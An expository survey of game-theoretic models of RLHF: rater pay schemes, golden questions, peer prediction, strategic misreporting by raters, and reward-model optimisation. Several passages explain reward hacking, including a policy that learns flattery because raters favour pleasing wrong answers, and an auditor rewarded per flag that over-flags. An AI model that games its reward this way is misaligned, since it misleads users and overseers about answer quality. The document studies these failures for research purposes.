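# Game-theoretic formulations of LLM alignment and training feedback

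## Who are the players when a language model is trained on feedback?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. This makes the model fluent but does not make it follow instructions, so developers add another stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out an early version for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, and its three-step recipe became standard.

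The recipe treats feedback as a measurement, but the people who give it work for wages and have their own views. Training also pushes the model towards whatever scores well, whether or not it is good. Other AI systems now do some of the comparing and checking. Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, can describe these interactions, and researchers have used it in two main ways. Some borrow the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party sets the terms and another acts under them with its own interests. Others set up a contest in which the trained system has to do well against an opponent.

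### One prompt, two responses

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that can give only two answers to a political question, one left-leaning and one neutral. The starting model, called the *reference model*, gives the left-leaning answer 90% of the time, but the user prefers the neutral one. In Ouyang and colleagues' recipe, the reference model comes from supervised training on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. The model that feedback then changes is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

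A *rater* reads the two answers and picks one, though raters often see more than two. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, and had them rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The usual assumption about how raters choose is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

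$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Wang and colleagues give the neutral answer a value of 2 to the user and the left-leaning answer a value of 1. If the raters' choices follow the same scores, they pick the neutral answer 73% of the time. Economists have long used this formula to infer what people want from what they choose. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies it as the binary logit model.

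The developer never sees the hidden scores, only the choices. So the next step is to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Only the gap between the two scores appears here, so comparisons cannot fix the overall level of the reward. The fit is also far from perfect. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time.

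Finally the developer updates the policy to score well on the reward model without straying too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for that difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

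### The policy's best response

In game theory a *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other players have done. Once the reward is fixed, the policy's best response has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Write out the KL term and take $-\beta$ outside the sum, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

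The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best response. It multiplies each response's old probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then rescales the results to sum to one.

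With two responses the formula is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

In the political example, with $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of the left-leaning answer start at 9 to 1 and fall to about 3.3 to 1, so the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, up from 10%. The user and most of the raters prefer the neutral answer, but the policy still gives it less often than the left-leaning one because the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same rewards would make the policy give the neutral answer almost always.

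Real training only approximates this optimum. For a language model, the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text, so estimating it takes a great deal of computation. Ouyang and colleagues instead use a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to approach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward in terms of the policy. When they substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model, $Z(x)$ cancels, and the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Their method, DPO, has no separate reward model, but it does not change the raters or their incentives.

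### Where strategic behaviour can enter

The discussion so far assumes that raters report their preferences honestly, if noisily. Rawat notes that raters may instead be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and that the platform that hires them also influences who the raters are. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison saves time by clicking without reading. Suppose half of the comparisons in the political example are coin flips. Raters then appear to prefer the neutral answer only 62% of the time instead of 73%, the learned gap between the scores shrinks from 1 to 0.47, and the best response gives the neutral answer 15% of the time instead of 23%. Random clicking weakens the feedback without favoring either answer, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

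Unlike a rater who flips a coin, a rater who lies can choose which answer to favor. If a quarter of the raters read carefully but always report a preference for the left-leaning answer, because they want the model to give it, the neutral answer's share drops to 12%. That is a bigger loss than the coin flips caused, even though there are only half as many bad comparisons.

The developer cannot identify either kind of rater from the data alone, because honest people also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they considered high for such a complex task. Researchers in earlier work on summarising text agreed with each other about as often. A strange choice may come from a careless rater, a dishonest one, or someone with unusual taste. Reading carefully is therefore *hidden effort*, which the developer has to infer from noisy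 results.

The policy can also cause problems, even if every rater is careful and honest. Its best response depends on the learned reward, with no separate term for what the user wants. If the reward model overrates a response by $\delta$, the odds of that response go up by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default in their experiments, so an error of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 148. The result is called *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the behaviour it was meant to measure gets worse. Flattery is a simple example. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, point out that raters may struggle to tell an uncomfortable correct answer from a pleasing wrong one. The reward model then puts too much weight on pleasing people, and the policy learns to do the same.

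Some pipelines add a second model. It may be an attacker that writes prompts meant to draw harmful output from the policy, a judge that compares responses in place of a human rater, or an auditor that looks for bad outputs and flags them. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, Cai, Zhao and colleagues find attackers mostly in work on safety, and evaluating models mostly where developers want to rely less on human labels. A second model also adds a second training signal that can go wrong. For example, if a developer rewards an auditor for every flag, the auditor is likely to flag too many outputs.

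### The kinds of game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The same training pipeline can be modeled as several games, depending on who counts as a player and how the payoffs are defined.

In a *principal-agent* problem, the principal offers a *contract*, a rule fixed in advance that ties pay to something measurable. The agent then chooses an action that suits it under that rule. If the agent is a rater, the action is how carefully to read, the measurable thing is the set of submitted comparisons, and the contract is the pay scheme. The agent can also be the policy. Wang and colleagues treat the party that supplies the reward model as the principal, the language model as the agent, the response as the outcome, and the reward as the payment. The KL penalty roughly corresponds to the agent's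 cost of effort, since the policy incurs it by moving away from the reference model. On this reading, reward hacking is a problem with the contract, because the contract rewards something other than what the principal wants.

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then makes a best response. Contracts fit this pattern because the principal announces the terms before the agent acts. In Wang and colleagues' example, if the leader announces the user's true values, 1 and 2, as rewards, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time and the user gets an average value of 1.23. A leader who anticipates the policy's response can instead announce rewards of 0 and 3. The policy then gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, which raises the user's average true value to 1.69. The best rewards to announce therefore need not match what the leader actually values. The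 leader cannot exaggerate them without limit, though, because a policy pulled very far from the reference model may produce incoherent text that still scores well.

It isn't obvious who should count as the leader. Wang and colleagues give that role to the supplier of the reward, but they cite other papers in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. Both readings have some merit, because developers can collect new comparisons on the updated policy, retrain the reward model and update the policy again, so each side moves after the other.

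In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An attacker that scores a point whenever the policy produces something harmful, and costs the policy a point each time, is playing such a game. Comparisons between two policies can also have this form. Each policy proposes a response and its payoff is the chance that raters prefer it. The two chances add up to one, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting one half from each makes it zero-sum. If $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the first player's payoff, the cautious choice for that player solves

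$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

which means picking the policy whose worst case, over every opponent the game allows, is best. This is the *minimax* choice.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In symbols, $U_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ for every player $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i$, where $U_i$ is that player's payoff and $\pi_{-i}^*$ denotes the other players' strategies. In the earlier example with two political answers, two policies could compete for the raters' preference without a KL penalty. If both always give the neutral answer, each wins half the time. A policy that switched to the left-leaning answer would win only 27% of the time, so neither gains by switching, and the pair is an equilibrium. Unlike in a Stackelberg game, neither player commits first.

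Many training set-ups are neither purely hostile nor purely cooperative. Game theorists call a game *general-sum* when the payoffs need not add up to any fixed total. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds such a game from a *solver* that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to inspect the answers. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, but loses some reward for each inspection and more for a false alarm. An unnecessary audit of a good answer lowers the auditor's reward without changing the solver's, so the two rewards have no fixed total. Both models' rewards are meant to produce outcomes that a human principal values, and the principal has separate payoffs. In one version of the game, the principal receives 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer that the auditor catches,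 and −1 for a wrong answer that the auditor misses.

In the principal-agent family, a developer designs pay or rewards so that a rater or model with different interests does what the developer wants. The main difficulty is that the developer can measure only part of what matters. In the adversarial family, the trained system faces an opponent that tries to beat it or expose its mistakes, and the aim is for the system to do well even against the strongest opponent the game allows.

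### What an incentive means for a model

The word "incentive" has its everyday meaning for human raters, who want money, have limited time, and can think about how to earn more in less time. None of this has to be true of a language model. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal locally makes that behaviour more probable, and they contrast this with a model that consciously reasons about rewards.

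The two-answer example shows what that amounts to. Let $p$ be the current probability of the neutral answer and $q$ its probability under the reference model, and let training adjust the log-odds of $p$. The slope of the objective is

$$p(1-p)\left[(r_N - r_L) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)\right],$$

where $r_N$ and $r_L$ are the rewards of the neutral and the left-leaning answer. At the start $p = q = 0.1$, the second part in the brackets is zero, and the slope is positive, so each update makes the neutral answer a little more likely. The push fades as $p$ grows and stops at 23%, which is the best response from the formula above. Nobody inside the system has compared the two payoffs. A slope was positive for a while and then it was zero.

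In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people often wrongly assume a trained system wants reward. He says reward strengthens whatever led to it, and the system need not want reward or represent it at all. He imagines a person who trains an AI to put away trash by pressing a button each time it succeeds. Training strengthens the computations that find and move trash. It has never strengthened any plan to press the button, so there is no particular reason to expect the AI to pursue that. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, such as PPO. Turner admits that he had not worked out what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap matters because such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards.

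Game-theoretic models can work without establishing what a system wants. Wang and Huang take the "as if" position that the economist Milton Friedman defended in 1953, which holds that a model of behaviour should be judged by its predictions, whatever goes on inside the actor. They require only that some objective of the assumed form would produce the AI's choices. Economists can check this by testing whether choices under different budgets are consistent. According to Rawat, experiments on language models have so far found choices that look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and the findings change with the prompt and the model version. He advises against reading them as evidence of a stable utility function.

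The "as if" reading also does not establish that training reaches the equilibrium. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does the best-response formula, however large the reward. A response that the reference model produces once in a billion samples may have a high probability under $\pi^*$, but it may never be sampled during training, in which case the reward cannot reinforce it.

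## How can raters be paid to label carefully?

A company that buys comparisons wants raters to read carefully, but it sees only their choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several preference datasets in which more than 20% of the labels are noise. It studies how far a company can prevent this by checking part of the work and tying pay to the result. It assumes that raters care only about money and effort, so it doesn't cover raters who lie to steer the model.

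### A rater who is careful part of the time

The model has one hidden quantity, the probability $\eta$ that the rater reads a comparison carefully. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If careful raters choose the first response with probability $p$, this rater chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,(p - \tfrac12).$$

The political example with half of its comparisons decided by coin flips is the case $\eta = 0.5$.

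The rater's payoff is $G(w) - E(\eta)$, where $w$ is the pay, $G$ is the value of money to the rater, and $E$ is the effort of being careful. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which makes the rater averse to risk. $E$ rises faster as $\eta$ approaches 1, because the last lapses of attention are the hardest to remove. The company's payoff is $\mu(\eta) - w$, where $\mu$ is the value of the data. The rater can turn the job down and get a payoff of $U_0$ elsewhere.

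If the company could see the rater's level of care $\eta$, it would write it into the contract and pay a fixed wage that just covers the effort and the outside option, $G(w) = U_0 + E(\eta)$. It would choose the $\eta$ that makes $\mu(\eta) - w$ largest. Economists call this outcome the *first-best*. But the company sees only the results of $n$ checked items. It announces how pay will depend on them, and the rater then picks the $\eta$ that suits them best. The company's best outcome under this restriction is the *second-best*. The difference between the company's two payoffs is what it loses by not seeing $\eta$, and Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how fast this loss shrinks as $n$ grows.

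### How steep the pay has to be

Suppose the company mixes in golden questions, comparisons with a known answer, and careful raters get them right with probability $p$. A rater with care $\eta$ is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(p-\tfrac12)$, so going from no care to full care raises accuracy by $p - \tfrac12$. Let pay rise in a straight line with the share of correct answers, with slope $b$. The rater adds care until the extra pay no longer covers the extra effort, which gives

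$$b = \frac{E'(\eta^*)}{p - \tfrac12}$$

for a company that wants care $\eta^*$. At $p = 0.95$ the denominator is 0.45, and at $p = 0.55$ it is 0.05. The pay must therefore be nine times steeper for the ambiguous questions.

Suppose the target is $\eta^* = 0.9$ and one more percentage point of care over a batch of work costs the rater 9 cents' worth of effort. A rater who gets every golden question right then has to earn $20 more than one who gets them all wrong if the questions are clear, and $180 more if they are ambiguous. With 20 golden questions, that is $1 per correct answer in the clear case and $9 in the ambiguous case. Pay also depends far more on luck when the questions are ambiguous, with a standard deviation of about $20 compared with $1.30 for clear ones. The company would need more than 200 times as many ambiguous questions to bring the standard deviation down to $1.30.

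Liu, Wang and colleagues show that if a rater is indifferent to risk, the company can reach the first-best with any number of checks, even one, because only average pay matters to such a rater. But their proof allows payments of any size in either direction. In the ambiguous case, the rater earns $98 on average from the sloped part of the pay, so if the batch is supposed to cost $20, the base payment has to be minus $78. The rater would have to pay the company $78 to start the job, which few people would do.

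### Linear pay and pass/fail bonuses

A risk-averse rater wants compensation for uncertain pay, roughly in proportion to the variance of that pay. This premium accounts for most of the company's shortfall. Under linear pay, the rater's pay depends on the average of $n$ checks. The variance of an average falls as $1/n$, so the shortfall does too. Liu, Wang and colleagues also prove that no other contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than order $1/n$, although one might reduce it by a constant factor.

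Companies often prefer something simpler, such as a bonus for every rater who passes a test. Here the shortfall shrinks much more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove this for a wide class of tests, and the case with normally distributed scores shows why. Let each check give a noisy score with mean $\eta$ and variance 1, and let the company pay a bonus $B$ if the average score is at least $\tau$. Write $z = \sqrt{n}\,(\eta - \tau)$ for the rater's safety margin. The chance of getting the bonus is $\Phi(z)$, the normal distribution function, and a little more care raises the expected bonus at the rate $B\sqrt{n}\,\phi(z)$, where $\phi$ is the bell curve. The rater stops adding care when this equals the marginal cost:

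$$\phi(z) = \frac{E'(\eta)}{B\sqrt{n}}.$$

The bell curve crosses that level on both sides of the threshold, and the rater's best choice is the crossing on the upper side. The chance of failing there is approximately

$$1 - \Phi(z) \approx \frac{\phi(z)}{z} = \frac{E'(\eta)}{B\sqrt{n}\,z},$$

and since $z$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, the chance of failing is of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. With only two pay levels, the variance of the pay shrinks at the same rate.

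A rater who is well above the threshold is almost certain to get the bonus, so a little more care earns almost nothing. The rater therefore eases off until the risk of failing becomes significant. More checks make the test more precise, which lets the rater stay closer to the threshold. If the marginal cost of care equals the bonus, a rater facing 100 checks fails 4.8% of the time, and one facing 10,000 checks fails 0.33% of the time. A hundred times as many checks therefore reduce failures by a factor of only about 15. If the rater had kept the original distance from the threshold, the chance of failing with 10,000 checks would have been practically zero.

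Ordinary hypothesis testing describes that last case. The gap between 80% care and 95% care is fixed, so a statistician's chance of confusing them falls exponentially with the number of checks, $n$. A rater who adapts to the test narrows the gap as $n$ grows, at a rate of about $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, which cancels most of the benefit of adding checks. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that pass/fail contracts do reach an exponential rate when the worker can choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Even the smallest reduction in effort is then large enough for a long test to detect easily. But attention doesn't come in a few fixed levels, so the slower rate is more realistic for raters.

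### Experts, repeats and golden questions

Every check in this model passes with probability $(1 + c\eta)/2$, where $c$ measures how much one check reveals. A rater who flips a coin ($\eta = 0$) passes half the time whatever $c$ is. For golden questions, $c = 2p - 1$. Under linear pay, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as $1/c^2$, so a company that doubles $c$ needs at most a quarter as many checks for the same shortfall.

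The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same items and count agreements. On a given item, the expert's $c$ is $4(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$, where $p_e$ is the expert's own probability of choosing the first response. If careful raters and the expert both favor the same response 70% of the time, $c$ is only 0.16, because counting agreements can't distinguish honest disagreement from carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 items per rater on three real preference datasets, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra. It would need far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, which contains mostly clear comparisons. A rater may label about 1,000 items a week, so expert checks could mean redoing a large part of the work, and the company might as well have the experts label everything.

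Their alternative is to show a rater some comparisons twice and count how often the two answers match. A careful rater should give the same answer both times, even though other careful raters may disagree with it. If a careful rater contradicts an earlier answer with probability $\delta/2$, then $c = 1 - \delta$. With $\delta$ set to 0.02, this check generally beats expert checks in their simulations, by the widest margin on PKU, where most comparisons are close.

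How well a consistency bonus would work on real raters depends on whether careful raters give stable answers and careless raters give random ones. Careful raters may not be stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct an opinion on the spot from cues in the question, especially on the value judgements that matter most for alignment. The bonus could therefore penalize people who read carefully and were undecided. Careless raters may also be consistent, since a rater who always picks the longer response without reading either one passes every repeat check.

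A rater who always picks the longer response will fail any golden question where that response is wrong. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for golden questions. The answer must be clear, so that failing indicates carelessness and not a difference in taste, and the question must look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only on the test questions. To find such questions cheaply, they take the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the dataset's labels for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. They suggest having experts remove the remaining errors and using a few tens to a hundred questions, because raters can share what they know and identify a small set.

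Golden questions can miss careless raters because their answers are clear. The model assumes that a rater is equally careful on every item. But a rater who glances at each pair, answers the obvious ones correctly and guesses on the close ones will look perfect, even though the company may most need help with the close ones.

### A test with 90 paid raters

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried golden questions on Prolific, an online platform that recruits paid study participants. They asked 90 people to pick the safer of two responses in nine comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Two of the nine were golden questions, and everyone who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like any other comparison. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added line telling them which response to select, as in a common survey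 attention check.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven questions, using the dataset's labels as the correct answers. Among people given the natural golden questions, those who passed scored 92.2% and those who failed scored 81.1%, a gap of 11.1 percentage points. Among those given the instructed questions, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7.0 points. The larger gap suggests that natural golden questions better separate careful raters from careless ones.

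The difference is small. With seven questions per person, 11.1 points is less than one answer, and 7.0 points is about half an answer. Two golden questions are also far fewer than the theory requires, since someone guessing at random passes both a quarter of the time. More importantly, everyone was offered the same bonus, with no group on flat pay for comparison, so the experiment tests the check but can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, and nobody trained a model on the labels, so the effect on a trained model is unknown.

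Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, do report a gain in a trained model, which they get by discarding the labels of inattentive users. They consider ordinary chatbot users who are sometimes asked to choose between two responses. Nobody pays these users, and the platform can't plant golden questions or repeats among their own queries. So the researchers generate one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should pick each equally often. An algorithm estimates each user's $\eta$ from these choices to determine whose labels to keep. The method requires outside information about how much better the stronger model is, because a fully attentive user who prefers it 60% of the time makes the same choices on average as a user with $\eta = 0.2$ who would prefer it every time if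 attentive.

### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction dispenses with known answers and pays a rater by comparison with what other raters said. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the idea in 2005. Paying for plain agreement would be a mistake, since raters who always click the first response always agree. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh that subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. If raters $i$ and $j$ share a task, rater $i$'s bonus is proportional to

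$$\mathbf{1}[\text{they agree}] - f_i f_j - (1-f_i)(1-f_j),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the shares of their other tasks on which each chose the first response. Two people who always click the first response get $1 - 1 = 0$. Two coin-flippers get 0 on average. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, on questions where either answer is equally likely to be correct, agree 68% of the time and get 0.18.

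In the hidden-effort model, the average bonus on such questions is $2\eta_i\eta_j(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The bonus is proportional to the other rater's care, so a rater has no reason to read if nobody else does. Liu and Chen acknowledge this equilibrium and another in which everybody reads carefully but reports the opposite, which pays the same as honesty. They assume that raters settle on an equilibrium with the highest pay. The effect of ambiguity is squared because the answer used for comparison is itself noisy. If $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.55, pay must be 81 times steeper, compared with nine times for golden questions.

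A shared shortcut is a bigger problem because it can pay more than careful reading and takes almost no effort. If all raters pick the longer response, and it appears first half the time, they always agree and each gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Two fully careful raters with $p = 0.95$ get only 0.405. Honest effort does best in Liu and Chen's model because the model contains no such shortcut. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) instead proposes occasional checks against trusted answers.

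The standard rules also fit comparisons poorly. They estimate chance agreement from other tasks, which makes sense if the tasks are alike, but "A or B?" and "B or C?" are different questions with related answers. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) uses this relation to set a payment with a bonus and a penalty, the first for pairwise comparisons to its authors' knowledge. It assumes a form of transitivity, in which people who tend to prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C at least as strongly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend the idea to whole rankings, such as those Ouyang and colleagues collected. They pay a rater according to how many pairs of items the rater and one randomly drawn peer put in the same order. Truthful rankings earned more in their experiments, but the data were synthetic or concerned preferences for sushi, so it remains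 open whether the method works for long chatbot answers.

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan directly address the feedback used for reward models. A rater in their model chooses how much effort to spend and whether to report the result truthfully. A rater can thus read carefully and still lie, which the coin-flip model rules out. They define three properties a good payment rule should have. *Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility* is aimed at equilibria in which raters answer without reading. *$\omega$-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility* concerns truthful reporting as a best response when each rater has beliefs about what the others know. *Effort Competitiveness* concerns the incentive to work hard. Their proposed rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, pays raters for agreeing with their peers. They write that they "hope to prove" that it has all three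 properties, so it doesn't yet come with a guarantee. The same payment ideas come up again when the graders are language models.

### What the company has to know about its raters

The slow rates for bonuses and linear pay depend entirely on the assumption that raters are risk-averse. Liu, Cai and colleagues defend this assumption by citing experiments on how people choose between gambles. It is plausible for a rater whose rent depends on a weekly bonus, but less so for one who earns small, frequent bonuses. Luck averages out over the weeks, so that rater behaves more like a risk-neutral one, for whom a single check is enough.

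Work on peer prediction usually assumes that raters value each extra unit of score equally. This assumption fails when a company uses the score to decide a pass/fail bonus, because a rater may then prefer a safe mediocre score to a better average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes a stronger guarantee, that honest effort should make a rater at least as likely to reach any given score as any other strategy would. This protects the incentive for every rater who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk. The paper also warns that paying for effort can disadvantage people with little time or little familiarity with the task.

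Effort costs are a bigger practical problem, because the formula for the slope contains $E'$, which the company can't observe. Suppose the cost of care is quadratic and the company aims for $\eta = 0.9$ with linear pay. If care costs 20% more than the company thought, the rater chooses 0.75 instead. A pass/fail bonus is less sensitive to this mistake. The rater's distance from the threshold depends on the cost only through a logarithm, so in the example with 100 checks the same mistake lowers care by about 0.01. This fits a remark by Liu, Cai and colleagues that linear pay gives the company less control over what the rater does, despite its better rate. But if the company misjudges the cost badly enough, a rater offered the pass/fail bonus stops trying.

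Peer prediction needs similar knowledge. The mechanism in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) can scale payments to induce effort if the company knows the highest cost of effort any rater might have. Liu and Chen instead try to learn the right bonus by varying it over many rounds and observing how often raters agree. If two equally accurate raters match with probability $m$, each is right with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{2m-1}$, so the company can infer accuracy without any known answers. Raters might hold back at first to push the bonus up, so Liu and Chen divide them into two groups to weaken that incentive. The inference is unreliable for preferences, because the formula treats every difference in taste as an error. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, which the formula converts into 84% accuracy.

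### Raters who hand the work to AI

All these schemes assume that a rater has to read the responses to pass a check, but a rater can now paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing their training work with AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who work on language processing and related subjects, and 44% had noticed AI use in data they had collected from online workers. Neither source gives the share of preference labels that come from AI. The survey covers written answers, and the respondents' most common clues were stylistic patterns and unusually fast work. AI use is harder to spot when raters only click on the response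 they prefer, because a click has no writing style and a rater can wait before clicking to avoid looking too fast.

A rater who consults a chatbot would do well on most of the checks above. A chatbot tends to give the same answer twice, so the rater usually passes the repeat check. Golden questions chosen by a reward model are ones an AI can answer easily. Peer prediction may even reward this, because raters who consult the same chatbot agree far more often than they would by chance, as do raters who all pick the longer response. The company would measure a high $\eta$ and pay for it, even though the labels contained no information about what people prefer.

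*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) draws on peer prediction to detect labels that raters copied from a chatbot. One way to adapt the payment is to collect a chatbot's answer to every item and reward only the agreement between raters that this answer doesn't explain. Two raters who both copy the chatbot then earn nothing for matching, but they are still paid for agreeing on a flaw that the chatbot missed. How well this works depends on how accurately the company guesses which chatbot its raters use.

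## What happens when raters misreport on purpose?

A rater who reads every comparison carefully can still lie about which response is better. Bonuses for careful work do little to prevent this, because a rater with strong views may care more about the responses users get from the finished model than about the money.

Researchers model deliberate misreporting in two ways. A *strategic rater* wants the policy to follow their own preferences and lies only when that helps, so a developer tries to remove the reason to lie. This can work even if every rater is strategic. A *corrupting adversary* may change a fixed share of the labels in any way, for any reason. The developer then tries to limit the damage from a minority of false labels, and has to rely on the other raters being honest.

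### How one rater can steer the policy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by $d$ known features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its length or formality. Rater $i$ gives the features weights $\theta_i$ and scores the response by the weighted sum $r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The rater's payoff is the average score of the final policy's responses. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights, while a strategic rater picks other weights and answers as if those were true. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can raise their expected payoff this way, whatever the other raters do. The developer wants to maximize welfare, the average payoff across all $k$ raters.

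Suppose there are five raters whose true weights on formality are −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The policy can be informal (−1) or formal (+1), and it follows the sign of the average reported weight. If all five report truthfully, the average is −0.06 and the policy is informal. If the last rater instead reports a weight of 1, the average becomes +0.1 and the policy turns formal. That rater's payoff rises from −0.2 to 0.2, while the average payoff of all five raters falls from 0.06 to −0.06.

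A rater who only clicks on responses can't report a weight of 1 directly, but can exaggerate by hiding their doubts and choosing the same side more often. If two responses differ by one unit of formality, a rater with a weight of 0.2 picks the formal one 55% of the time, and a rater with a weight of 1 picks it 73% of the time. This exaggeration is hard to distinguish from innocent behaviour, since someone who mildly prefers formal answers might click on the formal one every time without meaning to mislead anyone.

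Raters can also lie about features they don't care about. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, response A has features (0.5, 0.5) and response B has (0.75, 0). The first rater cares only about the first feature, and the second rater only about the second. With honest reports, A has a total score of 1 and B has 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, A's total falls to 0.5 and the method picks B. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the payoff of the worst-off rater.

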